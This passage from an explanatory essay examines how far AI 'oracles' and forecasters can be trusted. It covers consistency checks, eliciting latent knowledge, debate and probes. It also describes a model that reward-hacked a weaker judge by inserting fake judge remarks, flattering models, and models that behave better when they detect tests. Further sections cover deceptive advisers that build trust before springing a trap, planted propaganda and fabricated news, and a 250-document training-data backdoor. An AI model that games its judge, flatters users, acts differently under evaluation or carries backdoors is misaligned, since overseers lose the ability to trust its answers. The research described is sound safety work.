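*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by a group that included Paleka and Tramèr, measures the size of such errors by the profit that somebody could make with certainty by trading against the forecaster. With the logarithmic score, the calculation for the example works like this:

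| Answers for A and not A | Total score if A happens | Total score if A doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | −1.204 | −1.609 |
| 55% and 45% | −1.194 | −1.599 |

The corrected answers score about 0.010 better in both cases, and this guaranteed gain measures the inconsistency. The less consistent forecasters in the study tended to have worse Brier scores once the outcomes were known. A quick consistency check can therefore give some indication of accuracy, though the correlation may not hold for a system that developers have trained to pass the check.

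Inconsistency remains common in recent systems. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built from GPT-5.1 and a search engine. For each question, another model wrote related questions, such as ones about the opposite event, a full set of alternatives whose probabilities should add up to 100%, or a chain of events in which each implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so the second event can't be less likely than the first.

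Yuan and colleagues then compared ways to repair the answers. For their own method, they trained a smaller language model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the probabilities together.

| Repair method | Brier score | Errors in probabilities that should add up to 100% | Errors in chains of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | 9.3% better | 86% smaller | 83% smaller |
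| Combining ten runs | 6.6% better | 42% smaller | 53% smaller |
| Mathematical adjustment to a consistent set | 2.8% better | None left | None left |
| Language model without special training | 4.0% worse | None left | None left |

The untrained language model removed every inconsistency these checks could detect but made the forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. So most of its gain in accuracy came from the evidence in the reasoning, which the probabilities alone did not contain.

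A consistent oracle can still be wrong because the rules of probability only restrict how its answers fit together. An oracle that gives rain a 10% chance and dry weather 90% is consistent even in a town where it rains every day. The oracle that misled the charity about its first programme would also pass a consistency check if it gave a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of failure. These checks can catch an oracle whose false answers contradict each other, but an oracle that keeps track of its false answers can keep them consistent.

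### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an oracle answers 300 test questions and gets every one right. These need to be questions with a right answer, since a single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong. If the oracle's true error rate is *e* and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If an oracle has an error rate of 1%, the chance that it answers 300 questions correctly in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Getting all 300 right therefore only just rules out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence, and slightly lower rates remain plausible. More generally, after *n* correct answers and no errors, the highest plausible error rate *e* satisfies (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e* for small *e*, this rate is about 3/*n*.

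| Correct answers without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows in 100,000 later answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 |

A single error in 300 answers raises the limit to about 1.6%. Where one wrong answer could be disastrous, few organisations could check enough answers to get a reassuringly low limit.

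The calculation assumes that testers chose the oracle before they saw its results. If a company tests 20 unrelated versions, each with a 1% error rate, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets all 300 answers right. The company might release that version and advertise its record, even though it is no better than the others.

The questions must also be independent. If the 300 questions are ten problems with 30 variations each, and the oracle gets either all or none of a problem's variations right, the test contains only ten independent results and the limit is about 26%. Real benchmarks can have this weakness. In a count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, half of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates.

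The 1% bound does not apply if later questions differ from the tested ones. For example, an oracle might never err on routine questions but get 30% of difficult ones wrong. If each test question has a 1% chance of being difficult, the oracle's expected error rate on the test is 0.3%, which is within the bound, and it has about a 41% chance of answering all 300 correctly. If users then bring it harder problems, and half of their questions are difficult, 15% of its answers will be wrong. The bound can also fail if a model recognises that it is being tested and answers differently.

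Testers can restore the bound by checking the answers to a random sample of users' questions, provided the oracle cannot predict which questions they will pick. The erasure events of a counterfactual oracle do this automatically. But the sample covers only what users asked during the sampling period, and the method works only if somebody can find out the right answer to every question drawn.

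## How can an oracle be tested when nobody can check its answers?

People would most want an oracle's help with questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a complicated plan has a side effect that no expert has thought of. The oracle may have worked out the answer, but testers also need to know whether that is the answer it gives.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

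Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted video would show nothing wrong, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. Information that the predictor represents but doesn't report is called latent knowledge.

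Developers could try to extract it by adding a "reporter", a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. They would train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened, then use it where people are unsure. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

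| Event | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief clumsily hangs a photograph of it in front of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless false picture | It is there | No | Yes |

People can correctly label only the first three events. Both reporters answer those correctly, so they have the same training error, and a million more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them. If people misjudge 100 of 10,000 training videos, training would favour a human simulator that reproduces the mistakes, because it matches every label while the direct translator disagrees with 100.

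An oracle trained to give answers that people judge correct is in the same position as the reporter. It could mislead people without aiming to deceive them, because it had learned to predict their judgements.

Christiano and colleagues did not claim that training would produce a human simulator. They thought it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already done the work of understanding the situation. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any method once they could describe a plausible case in which it failed. They considered three ways to get better labels:

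- **A person operates the vault and tries to fool other people.** This person knows which software flaw they exploited, and an observer may not think of it. But a reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks for every flaw that people know about. It would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.
- **AI assistants teach people more about the world.** People could then label harder cases. But training may give a predictor knowledge more cheaply than assistants can explain it, so the predictor could stay ahead of even the best-informed people.
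- **People adopt whichever model of the world predicts best.** That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a "diamond" or a "thief", so people could not use it to answer their questions.

Recording claims separately from facts, as in Scientist AI, is another partial answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that compares two worlds with identical videos, one where a diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A reporter that only simulates what a human would conclude from the video has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This is not enough, because a reporter that says the diamond is safe only when it is gone also gives different answers.

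### Signs of the problem in current models

A model can learn to give wrong answers that its judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in an experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. They had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

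The judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, claim that problems were flawed and insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it inserted these remarks about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. On problems without known answers, the developers would have seen only the rising approval.

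Human approval can have a similar effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Testers can catch crude sycophancy without knowing the right answer by asking the same question several times, with the user stating a different opinion each time, and checking whether the answer changes to match. But a model that always gave the answer most people expect would pass this test.

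Honesty benchmarks test whether what a model tells people matches what it appears to believe, rather than whether it is true. MASK, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, first uses a neutral question to establish the model's belief. It then pressures the model to give a different answer, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but not more honest. The method can expose a model that changes its answer under pressure, but not a human simulator, because its neutral answer is already the one people would believe.

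Leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave better when they recognise one. If nobody can check the answers, a model's good behaviour in tests may be the only evidence available.

### Advisers who may be lying

People who cannot check an oracle's answers may still be able to learn how to deal with an adviser who might be lying. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy, Häggström and Armstrong propose studying this in chess, where the result of the game eventually shows whether the advice was good.

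In one proposed test, researchers would train two oracles, both much stronger at chess than the player they advise. One would give the advice most likely to make the player win, and the other the advice most likely to make the player lose. A random draw would assign an oracle before each game, and the player would know only the odds of getting each one. Because training takes millions of games, the first players would be machines, and humans would take over later. The player would choose a move before hearing the oracle's suggestion, then keep that move or switch, so researchers could see whether the advice had any influence.

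The most important result would be how low the chance of an honest oracle must fall before players do best to ignore it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. In some games, advice is worth following even if it probably comes from a liar. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player may open only one. A random guess wins 10% of the time, so the player should open the recommended door whenever the chance of an honest oracle is above 10%.

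A variation shows when an oracle's good record is a reason to trust it. The player opens two doors in turn and gets a recommendation before each. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. An honest oracle recommends the door with the great prize first. A deceptive oracle has no reason to do so, because the player's gain would outweigh any harm the oracle could do on the second turn. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the next recommendation.

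Now suppose the great prize is worth £100, and another door hides a trap that costs the player £1,000 but works only if opened second. The deceptive oracle now does best by letting the player win the £100 to gain trust, then recommending the trap. Good advice on the first turn no longer distinguishes the two oracles. Similarly, an oracle's record on checkable questions may be weak evidence of its honesty on a later question with much more at stake.

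The proposal reports no experiments. It acknowledges that practice with chess oracles would not prepare people for a system able to manipulate them into acting against their own interests. It also warns that deceptive oracles could create dangerous information in fields other than chess. For instance, an oracle trained to sabotage simulated bridges might produce a design with a hidden flaw, and somebody might later use that design for a real bridge.

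People have since played similar games with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) analysed the first. A human played against the chess program Komodo 12 with advice from three people, one honest and two deceptive. Another person assigned the roles at random and told the advisers in private. The set-up resembles a variant in the original proposal, in which the player hears several recommendations at once, most of them deceptive.

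In an online discussion of the games, one dishonest adviser thought that the player had almost stopped trusting them by the time they made a particular suggestion. They also noted that a liar who recommends a subtly bad move can't easily back down, because an honest adviser would know the others were lying and have no reason to be persuaded by them. This suggests that a player can learn something from arguments between advisers that they would not learn from separate recommendations.

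The games were too few and too informal to establish how often players detect liars, and the advisers were far less capable than the oracles in the proposal. Participants also disagreed about how skilled the player should be. One objected that advising a complete novice was like giving a hard programming task to someone who had never written code. Another replied that people today may understand the safety of superintelligent AI about as poorly as such a novice understands chess. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so players can learn from their mistakes, which the owners of the vault could not do.

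### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than either of them. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge chooses the system that provided the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

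In one example debate, a person asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person, who judges the debate, may change their mind after every statement but doesn't have to think of any of these points unaided. The debate ends when one system predicts that no reply it could give would change the judge's mind. It stays short because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out everything else about Alaska and Bali.

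Debate can also settle questions that are too large for the judge to check. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If her figures add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that range in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and check whether that number is prime.

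Few questions can be divided this neatly, so researchers have tested whether debate helps people judge those that can't. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In both studies, judges chose between two answers before and after the discussion.

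| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, and a single adviser did not. Rahman and colleagues found that when a single adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Debate also led to better-calibrated confidence, with a Brier score of 0.231. People who heard from a single adviser scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50%. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many such errors in earlier experiments came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

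After a debate, judges in the study by Carro and colleagues still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

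Consultancy is also a weak standard of comparison, since a real adviser would not have to defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model argued for its own solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right, with or without hearing from a critic. The critic improved the judgements in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked their objections instead of just summarising them. Letting the strong model and the critic reply to each other made no measurable difference.

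Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the need to check a critic's claims is a problem for questions like the one about the diamond. A critic that says the camera image is false helps only if the judge can test that claim.

Judges can also be swayed by how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to cling to the first information they receive. Among 369 participants, the changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so randomly chosen rhetoric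 might have less effect, but training a system to win debates would also select for rhetoric that sways judges.

Kenton and colleagues tested such training by adding a critic to their mathematics experiment. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer fell after its peak.

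| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also saw a critique | 74.7% |
| The known right answer | 77.3% |

The benefit depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues restricted it to at most 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and that subjective questions may be harder to judge than mathematics.

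Even a perfect debate might not solve the vault problem. Christiano and colleagues included debate among the ways AI assistants could teach people more about the world. But a reporter could still learn to give the answers people would give after such a debate, and so leave out anything that no debate had explained to them.

### Reading a model's internal states

Testers could look for latent knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. A common tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to estimate whether a statement is true. Researchers choose the weights using statements they can already label as true or false.

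*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tests probes on models that researchers trained to make systematic errors, in addition problems for example, when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Across 12 datasets, the probes usually revealed the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially when applied to the network's middle layers.

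The most successful probe compared a model's activations when it read a question with each of two opposing answers. Its score measured how well it separated true answers from false ones, where 0% means no better than the model's own answers to Bob and 100% means as good as its answers to everyone else. The probe scored 89%, but only 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This drop is a concern because testers would need probes mainly for questions too hard for people to label.

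These models were also unusually easy to study. Each had learned to give right answers in one context and wrong ones in another, so it probably still contained the information needed for the right answer when Bob asked. A model that had always been rewarded for saying what people believe might represent the truth in a less accessible form, or might not use concepts like diamonds and thieves at all.

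Training a probe raises the same difficulty as training a reporter. Among statements that people can label, the true ones are also the ones people would believe, so a probe may track either property. Developers also could not safely reward a model whenever the probe classed its answers as honest. The probe would then become another judge, and the model could learn to produce activations that the probe classes as honest without giving more honest answers.

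## How can an oracle be misled?

An oracle can honestly report what it has worked out and still be wrong because someone has fed it falsehoods. People can plant false reports in the sources it searches or the text it learns from. They can also look for unusual questions that it gets wrong. According to one theoretical argument, reasoners inside the hypotheses a predictor considers could influence even an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power.

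### Planted news and chatbots

The Pravda network consists of nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets and spread Russian propaganda. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that the network published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims in 2025. Hardly anyone visits the sites, according to Tweakers' *Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws*. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to manipulate AI systems. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

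Researchers disagree about how well the tactic works. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run most of the audits. The first, Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers. Weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and got 5%. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, covered propaganda as well as false claims about health, companies and other subjects, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). In July 2026, NewsGuard and a broadcaster ran another test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

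| Audit | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Ten chatbots, 450 answers about 15 claims | 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it, 18% gave no information |
| April 2025 | Four chatbots, 416 answers to 13 questions | 5% supported the claim |
| August 2025 | Ten chatbots, false claims on many subjects | 35% repeated the claim |
| April 2026 | Claude, 20 answers about 10 pro-Kremlin claims | 15% repeated the claim |
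| July 2026 | Six chatbots, 30 questions about 15 claims | About 75% debunked the claim |

Alyukov and colleagues criticised the first audit because NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its rules for classifying answers. They also objected that the audit used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and counted some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's usual method includes requests from a pretend propagandist for help spreading the claim, so its overall rates do not show what an ordinary user would see. Alyukov and colleagues' own test was limited because its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, which they put to the chatbots 32 times each on a single day.

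The Claude audit's 15% figure comes from three of 20 answers, all to questions typical of ordinary users. Marchl and colleagues reported that Claude cited Russian state-affiliated media in all three, and that the rate for similar questions in seven earlier audits was 4%. If the true rate were still 4%, there would be about a 4% chance of three or more such answers in 20. The increase may be real, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

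NPR counted an answer as a success only if it began by challenging the false claim, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context, and that people rarely ask such questions. Some of that context was easy to miss, as when Meta AI presented an invented magazine report as real and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The chatbots still failed less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines, so someone who stopped using them would not necessarily be better informed.

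Alyukov and colleagues attribute most failures to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If grooming had worked broadly, they argue, chatbots would cite Pravda sites in response to all kinds of questions. But almost all of the 34 answers that cited these sites responded to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered, and only four cited them in support of a false claim. Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, because a propagandist can fill an existing void or create one by inventing an event that no reliable outlet has covered yet.

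### Planted news and forecasters

Forecasting systems depend heavily on recent news, so invented events are a particular problem for them. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested forecasters built on small open models with 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known. For each question, they added false news to an archive of 17.4 million genuine articles. One false article moved 56% of the forecasts that had opposed it across the 50% line. Rerunning the same forecaster without a false article moved 12%.

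Five false articles worsened the best forecaster's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37, much worse than always forecasting 50%. Forecasts shifted by an average of 21 percentage points whether the articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure blog.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, added a fabricated article to the documents a model had to read. The article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts about share prices and 74% of those about sport, politics and economics. Newer and larger models were no more resistant. The fabricated article changed 64% of decisions about shares, while a genuine article in its place changed about 22%, so the invented content mattered more than the addition of a document.

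A system that searches widely is more likely to find the planted article. On the share-price questions, a forecaster that searched once retrieved it in 17% of runs. Reconstructions of two leading systems, AIA Forecaster and one from the company xAI, retrieved it in about 90% because they ran many different searches. They also read more genuine news, which weakened the planted article's effect. When they searched for themselves, they reversed 33% and 41% of opposing forecasts about shares, and 63% and 74% of those about politics. Some of these reversals were due to random variation. The archives also held only a few thousand passages each, so a planted article competed with fewer passages than it would on the open web. But Lu and Zhang's forecasters usually found the false articles even in a much larger archive.

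The damage hardly shows in average accuracy. Before anyone knew what the share price would do, Zhang and Stadie decided whether each fabricated article would suggest a rise or a fall, so about half the articles turned out to be right.

| Direction of the fabricated article | Forecasts right without it | Forecasts right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Turned out right (96 questions) | 46% | 86% |
| Turned out wrong (87 questions) | 50% | 15% |
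| All 183 questions | 48% | 52% |

A user who checked only the last row would see no harm, although the forecasts now mostly followed the attacker's guesses. An attacker who knew the true answer and always planted the opposite would cause the loss in the middle row on every question.

The models could not reliably identify the false articles. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, they flagged 98% of the fabricated ones, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one article in 1,000 were false, only about two in 1,000 flagged articles would be false. A model cannot check a recent event against what it learned in training, so true news and invented news can look equally unfamiliar.

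### Falsehoods in the training data

An attacker could also plant text for developers to collect and train on. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to install a backdoor, a behaviour (in this case, producing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

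Planting 250 documents was enough to make the backdoor work in models of every size, but planting 100 was not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the total. Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for one that made an already trained chatbot comply with harmful requests.

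These results do not show that 250 documents could make a model believe a false claim. Nothing in the training data contradicts what a model learns about a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else, while accurate text would contradict a false claim about a war or a medicine. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also did not test more complicated behaviour, such as giving subtly wrong advice on one subject, which might require more documents.

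Even so, a backdoor could defeat the tests described earlier. A backdoored oracle could answer thousands of random questions correctly, because none of them would contain the trigger.

### Questions that an adversary chooses

An oracle with sound sources and training data can still fail if somebody finds a question unlike those it has learned to handle. In the best-known demonstration, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a leading program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their programs didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo by leading it into unusual positions where it made serious blunders. The method also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

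In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tried to fix the weakness by training on positions that people had constructed to expose it, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these changes protected against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original one, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples of the attack but not the attack in general.

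Go programs should be relatively easy to defend, since the rules are fixed and the programs learn by playing against an opponent. An oracle that answers questions about the whole world has many more unusual cases to handle.

A high average score on random questions gives little protection against an adversary who searches for questions the oracle gets wrong. Suppose an oracle gets one question in a million badly wrong. A test of 3,000 random questions has only a 0.3% chance of including one of these. An adversary who can put three million random questions to a copy of the oracle has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then use that question whenever it is profitable. For example, a manufacturer could submit slightly different versions of an unsafe design until the oracle approved one.

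The same thing can happen without a hostile person. If a program searches millions of plans for the one a predictor rates highest, it will tend to pick one that the predictor overrates.

### Tracing, weighing and abstaining

The most direct defence against planted news is to check where it came from. Lu and Zhang limited their forecaster to the 2,000 most common publishers in the archive, which stopped false articles from unknown sites without reducing accuracy. But the limit gave no protection against false articles that carried the names of approved publishers. Operators would need to verify the source outside the model, for example by accepting only articles that publishers have digitally signed. A list of approved publishers also excludes small outlets that may be the first to report something true.

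An oracle can also treat each report as something a source claimed, as Scientist AI's rewritten training data would. Suppose an event has a 10% prior chance. Someone would report it 90% of the time if it happened, and by mistake 1% of the time if it did not. A report then raises the probability to:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

Suppose there is also a 20% chance that somebody would plant a false report if the event did not happen. The chance of seeing a report in that case rises from 1% to about 21%, so the same report raises the probability of the event to only about 32%. Ten websites that copy the report add almost no evidence, but an independent eyewitness could add a lot. The 20% is hard to estimate because it depends on who would profit from a false belief and how easily they could spread it.

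An oracle can abstain when the evidence is poor, but NewsGuard's August 2025 audit suggests that chatbots now do so less often. In a year, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, while the share they answered falsely rose from 18% to 35%. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose less, from about 26% to 35%. Refusing can also withhold correct answers, whose share of all questions seems to have risen from about half to 65% as refusals fell.

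Refusing to answer can even aid censorship. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China false claims, compared with 24% for Western chatbots, mainly because the Chinese ones often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

Current forecasters rarely become more cautious by themselves when their sources conflict or look doubtful. When Zhang and Stadie gave models two fabricated articles that contradicted each other, 83% of the 614 written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged about which way the price would move. In AIA Forecaster, the component that reviews the other agents' work flagged the sourcing in 29% of runs with a fabricated article, but this almost never changed the forecast.

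Zhang and Stadie also tested two defences. One removes passages that a model judges to be fabricated, and the other splits the archive among several forecasters and takes the median of their answers. Each stopped a single false article but failed against a slightly more elaborate attack. Combining them gave more protection than either alone, but this also failed as the number of false articles grew. The combination also discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of decisions when nobody was attacking, whereas running the undefended system a second time changed about 9%. Only operators who control the archive can split it, so systems that search the open web cannot use this defence.

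### Could an ideal predictor be manipulated from within?

All of these failures involve limited knowledge or faulty data. The theoretical case concerns a predictor with neither problem. It uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every possible computer program and more to shorter ones. For a string of data *x*, such as a camera's recordings written in binary, the prior is:

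*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p* in bits)

The sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. To predict what comes next, the predictor discards all programs that contradict the data so far and takes a weighted average of the rest's predictions. No computer can do this exactly, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

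In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings could influence such a predictor from inside the programs it considers. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay that develops his argument, also discusses replies to it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of these beings work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior, and want to influence them.
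3. They can control what their program outputs, and make it match the data that such a predictor has seen.
4. Their program has at least as much weight as the one that honestly describes the predictor's own world.

The beings could then reproduce the true data until an important question came up, and answer that question with whatever would get the predictor's users to do what the beings wanted. Their record would be perfect until then, like that of the chess adviser who gives good advice to set up a trap.

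The first premise is plausible if the laws of physics have a short description, as many physicists hope, but nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify a universe with life. The second and third require a lot of the beings, who cannot observe the predictor and so have to guess what data it has seen and which programming language it uses to measure length. They would also have to divide their influence among many possible targets. A defender of the argument can reply that a civilisation with enormous resources could study these questions for a very long time, and would concentrate on the predictors whose answers matter most.

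The fourth premise depends on whether the beings' program is shorter than the honest one, which nobody can calculate. The honest program has to describe the laws of physics and then specify one camera's location in the universe. The beings can choose a place that is easy to describe and write their output there, which might make their program shorter. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so whichever program is 10 bits shorter has about 1,000 times the weight of the other.

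The beings could also cause only a limited number of large errors. Ray Solomonoff, who invented the prior, proved that if a program of *K* bits gives the true probabilities, the predictor's total expected squared error over all time is at most about 0.35*K*, or about 350 for a 1,000-bit program. But the beings could still save those errors for the most important questions.

Another objection is that a predictor with limited computing power can consider only programs it can run, so any beings inside them have less computing power than the predictor. Yet they would need to understand it well enough to control its answers. A participant in the discussion under *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* replied that this is no obstacle, because problems nearly always have some solutions that are far more efficient than others. For example, people can often predict what a program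 will do without running it. The reply shows that such differences in efficiency are possible, but not that beings inside a small program could exploit them.

Little of this applies directly to trained neural networks. Training adjusts a single network of fixed size rather than weighing every program by its length. A network also does far too little computation per answer to simulate a universe in which life evolves. But it can still represent reasoners, as a language model does when it predicts what a deceptive AI would write.

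The argument matters more for designs whose safety depends on matching a Bayesian posterior, such as Scientist AI. If manipulative hypotheses dominated the posterior, a predictor that matched it perfectly would give the manipulative answers. Developers could choose a prior that also penalises running time. If the penalty were one bit for each doubling of running time, a simulation of 10¹⁰⁰ steps would be penalised by about 332 bits. A non-manipulative program that computed the data from the laws of physics would receive a similar penalty, so the prior would mainly favour fast, approximate models, which do too little computation to simulate a civilisation.

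## How does confidence in predictive power lead researchers into error?

In the argument about the universal prior, the predictor has unlimited computing power, but even that would not let it foresee everything. A real predictor starts from imperfect measurements, and in some systems tiny errors soon ruin a forecast. Researchers who forget this overestimate what an oracle could do. They can also misjudge a predictor by trusting a flawed test or by assuming that anything that predicts well must understand what it predicts.

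### Chaos and the limits of foresight

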